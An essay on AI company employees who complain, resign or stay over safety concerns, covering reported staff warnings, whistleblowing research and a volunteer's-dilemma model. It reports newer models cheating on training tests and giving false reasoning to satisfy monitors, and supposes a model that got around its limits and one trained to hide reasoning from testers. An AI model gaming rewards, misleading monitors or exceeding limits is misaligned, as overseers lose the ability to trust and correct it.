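Complaining inside a company can also achieve nothing. Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, wanted to stop or change a Pentagon contract that he said placed no restrictions on killer robots or mass surveillance. He told the New York City Council that he had sent DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures. Hassabis passed them to two policy executives, but Google signed the contract before the two had finished evaluating them. Turner resigned in June. This is Turner's account, as reported in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* (Gioino, 2026), and the executives might tell it differently. He did what Hirschman would recommend, complaining in detail first and leaving once he had seen the result.

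### The staff warnings of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer thought their companies' most powerful unreleased models could safely go on sale. It relied on more than two dozen sources who knew about the companies' internal debates. According to Infobae's summary, these people worried that as models become more capable, they get better at cheating on the tests they are rewarded for passing in training. They also worried that the newest models show less of their reasoning, or give false reasoning that seems intended to satisfy the people monitoring them.

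Some of the sources thought the problems were solvable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. The companies could also keep their best models for internal use, but an Anthropic spokesperson replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" (International Business Times UK, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*). OpenAI said that new safety requirements might slow its releases. Six days earlier, it had announced that it now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour during training.

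Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed that unseen Open AI and Anthropic models are* adds that several employees thought their executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were and would put profit first.

Anonymous employees can say this far more safely than Coxon could, and two dozen sources are harder to dismiss than one. But readers can't tell how many people "many" means, whether the sources had worked on the models themselves, or whether the least worried employees had not contacted a journalist. Casar, the congressman who had questioned OpenAI about the dismissals, wanted the public to hear from the employees directly. A legislature could arrange that by calling them as witnesses. The New York City Council used subpoenas to compel testimony from Turner and from Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement.

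### Why people stay

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, responded to Coxon's resignation by agreeing with him. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent. He also wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one, though he believes it "is trying its best". He still works there, as does Samuel Marks. Speaking for himself and not for Anthropic, Marks said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

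A person can think a project is reckless and still work on making it less so, as a doctor can work for a boxing promoter. In his 2025 essay "Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave reasons of this kind for joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character. He thought companies like Anthropic were building something with a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, but he also thought the work could do a lot of good. He took seriously the worry that working there might distort his judgement.

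Staying has other advantages. The people training the models may be more careful if they eat lunch with safety researchers. Researchers who stay can also leave a written record of warnings, and are in a position to notice if something goes badly wrong. Critics answer that respected safety researchers make a company look responsible and help it recruit, even if it ignores them. They also doubt that people who say they are staying to blow the whistle will ever decide the time has come.

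Those criticisms don't refute Hubinger or Carlsmith, who may be doing valuable work, but they are much more damaging to somebody in Coxon's old job. A researcher who makes models more capable can't say the work itself reduces the danger. She has to argue that her presence makes the company more careful, or that she would be worse than useless elsewhere, and she should be able to give an example. In his announcement, Coxon asked researchers not to put their heads down and tell themselves that it is happening anyway, but to use the moment to "call for different conditions".

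### What happens to people who speak

The best evidence about what happens to employees who speak out comes from research on corporate fraud. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, auditors 10 per cent and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator, 7 per cent. Of the employees who gave their names, 82 per cent said they had been fired, had resigned under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly.

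That figure probably overstates the risk for an ordinary complaint. It covers employees who exposed large frauds in public and leaves out those whose employers quietly fixed the problem. Survey results for ordinary workers vary widely from year to year. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's survey of American employees, 44 per cent of those who had reported misconduct in 2017 said they suffered retaliation, and 79 per cent in 2020.

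Money seems to affect whether employees speak up. In American health care, where the law often lets employees who expose fraud against the government keep a share of the money it recovers, employees exposed 41 per cent of frauds, compared with 14 per cent in industries without such rewards. An AI researcher who reveals a danger that breaks no law usually gets no reward, and she may have shares to lose.

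Complaints can also help the company that receives them. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, studied more than a million reports that employees made through internal hotlines. Companies with more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and paid less to settle them. Perhaps the reports helped managers fix problems early, or perhaps well-run companies attract more reports and get into less trouble.

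AI companies seem to tolerate some kinds of speech better than others. Hubinger and Marks said publicly that their employer's technology might kill everyone, and their chief executive largely agreed. At OpenAI, Tomek Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Soon afterwards OpenAI fired him, though it denies that his safety concerns were the reason. An employee who expresses a general fear about AI asks very little of her managers, but one who tells outsiders about a particular model may make them lose a release and is much more likely to break a rule.

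### Waiting for somebody else

Suppose several researchers know that their company is hiding a danger. Having it revealed is worth 1 to each of them, but whoever speaks loses 0.2. If only one researcher knows, she speaks, because she ends up with 0.8 rather than 0. If two know, each would prefer the other to speak.

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this the volunteer's dilemma in 1985. Suppose each of n researchers keeps quiet with probability q. Someone who speaks gets 0.8. Someone who keeps quiet gets 1 if at least one other researcher speaks and 0 if none does, so on average she gets 1 − qⁿ⁻¹. In equilibrium the two expected payoffs are equal, so qⁿ⁻¹ = 0.2. The chance that all n researchers keep quiet is then qⁿ, or 0.2^(n/(n−1)).

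| Researchers who know | Chance that each one speaks | Chance that nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 2% | 20% |

Silence therefore becomes more likely as more people know about the danger, even though they all want someone to speak. The loss a person would suffer by speaking matters even more. If retaliation raised that loss from a fifth to a half of what speaking is worth, the chance that all ten kept quiet would rise from 17 to 46 per cent. If legal protection cut the loss to a twentieth, the chance would fall to about 4 per cent.

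The calculation assumes that revealing the danger would do good. When it would be a mistake, a larger group creates the opposite problem, the unilateralist's curse, because someone is more likely to reveal it wrongly. The calculation also leaves out that researchers differ in courage and in how much they have to lose, and that they can talk to each other.

The ten researchers can get out of the dilemma if they talk to each other. Suppose they write a letter and agree to publish it only if all of them sign. Nobody can then leave the job to the others, because anyone who refuses stops the letter. A researcher who expects the rest to sign gets 0.8 by signing and nothing by refusing. But one frightened person can block the letter, so the organisers might settle for seven signatures and collect them in private. Each signatory would probably risk less too, since a company can replace one researcher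 more easily than seven. If only one of the ten has to speak, the others can promise to share her legal bills and lost wages, which would cut the cost to 0.02 each.

People who draft a letter together have to share their evidence first, so acting together reduces the risk of a mistaken disclosure as well as the risk that nobody speaks up.

Coxon thinks that AI companies "only give lip service to slowing down in order to appease their employees" and avoid a mass exodus. The podcast host Wiblin agrees that they fear losing staff but is more hopeful about the results, and he urges employees to object loudly and sometimes to quit. In one of his examples, Anthropic had privately circulated a draft federal law that would have stopped states from imposing many of their own safety rules. After heavy criticism, the company said it would rewrite that part, though Wiblin thinks the changes it described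 would still leave states unable to halt a dangerous model.

### What the public can ask of a researcher

An organisation can also solve the volunteer's dilemma by making it somebody's job to speak. If everyone at a swimming pool knows who the lifeguard is, the swimmers don't have to wonder which of them should jump in. Similarly, a pretraining researcher can usually leave warnings to the safety staff, as long as they know what she knows and can act on it.

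Suppose a researcher trained the model that the evaluation lead tested. She remembers that the training rewarded the model for finishing tasks by any route, which would explain why it got around its limits. The evaluation lead may not know this. The researcher should tell her, even though her own job description doesn't mention safety reports, because it takes one conversation and few other people could do it. If the company then removes or ignores the evaluation lead, the researcher can no longer assume that somebody is dealing with the problem. She should ask who else has seen the result and whether they would join her in objecting.

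The public can also expect her not to do the harmful part herself. If her manager asks her to train the model to hide its reasoning from the people who test it, she should refuse, even if someone else would do it instead. A man who sells faulty smoke alarms can't defend himself by saying that the shop would have hired another salesman.

It is much harder to say that she has to resign. She can't know who would replace her or whether anyone would listen. Coxon still doesn't know whether he was right, although far more people listened to him than he could have expected. But if she stays because she thinks she can make the company more careful, she is making a prediction she can check. She could write down what she expects to change in the next year and what would persuade her to leave, and give a copy to a friend who doesn't work in AI.
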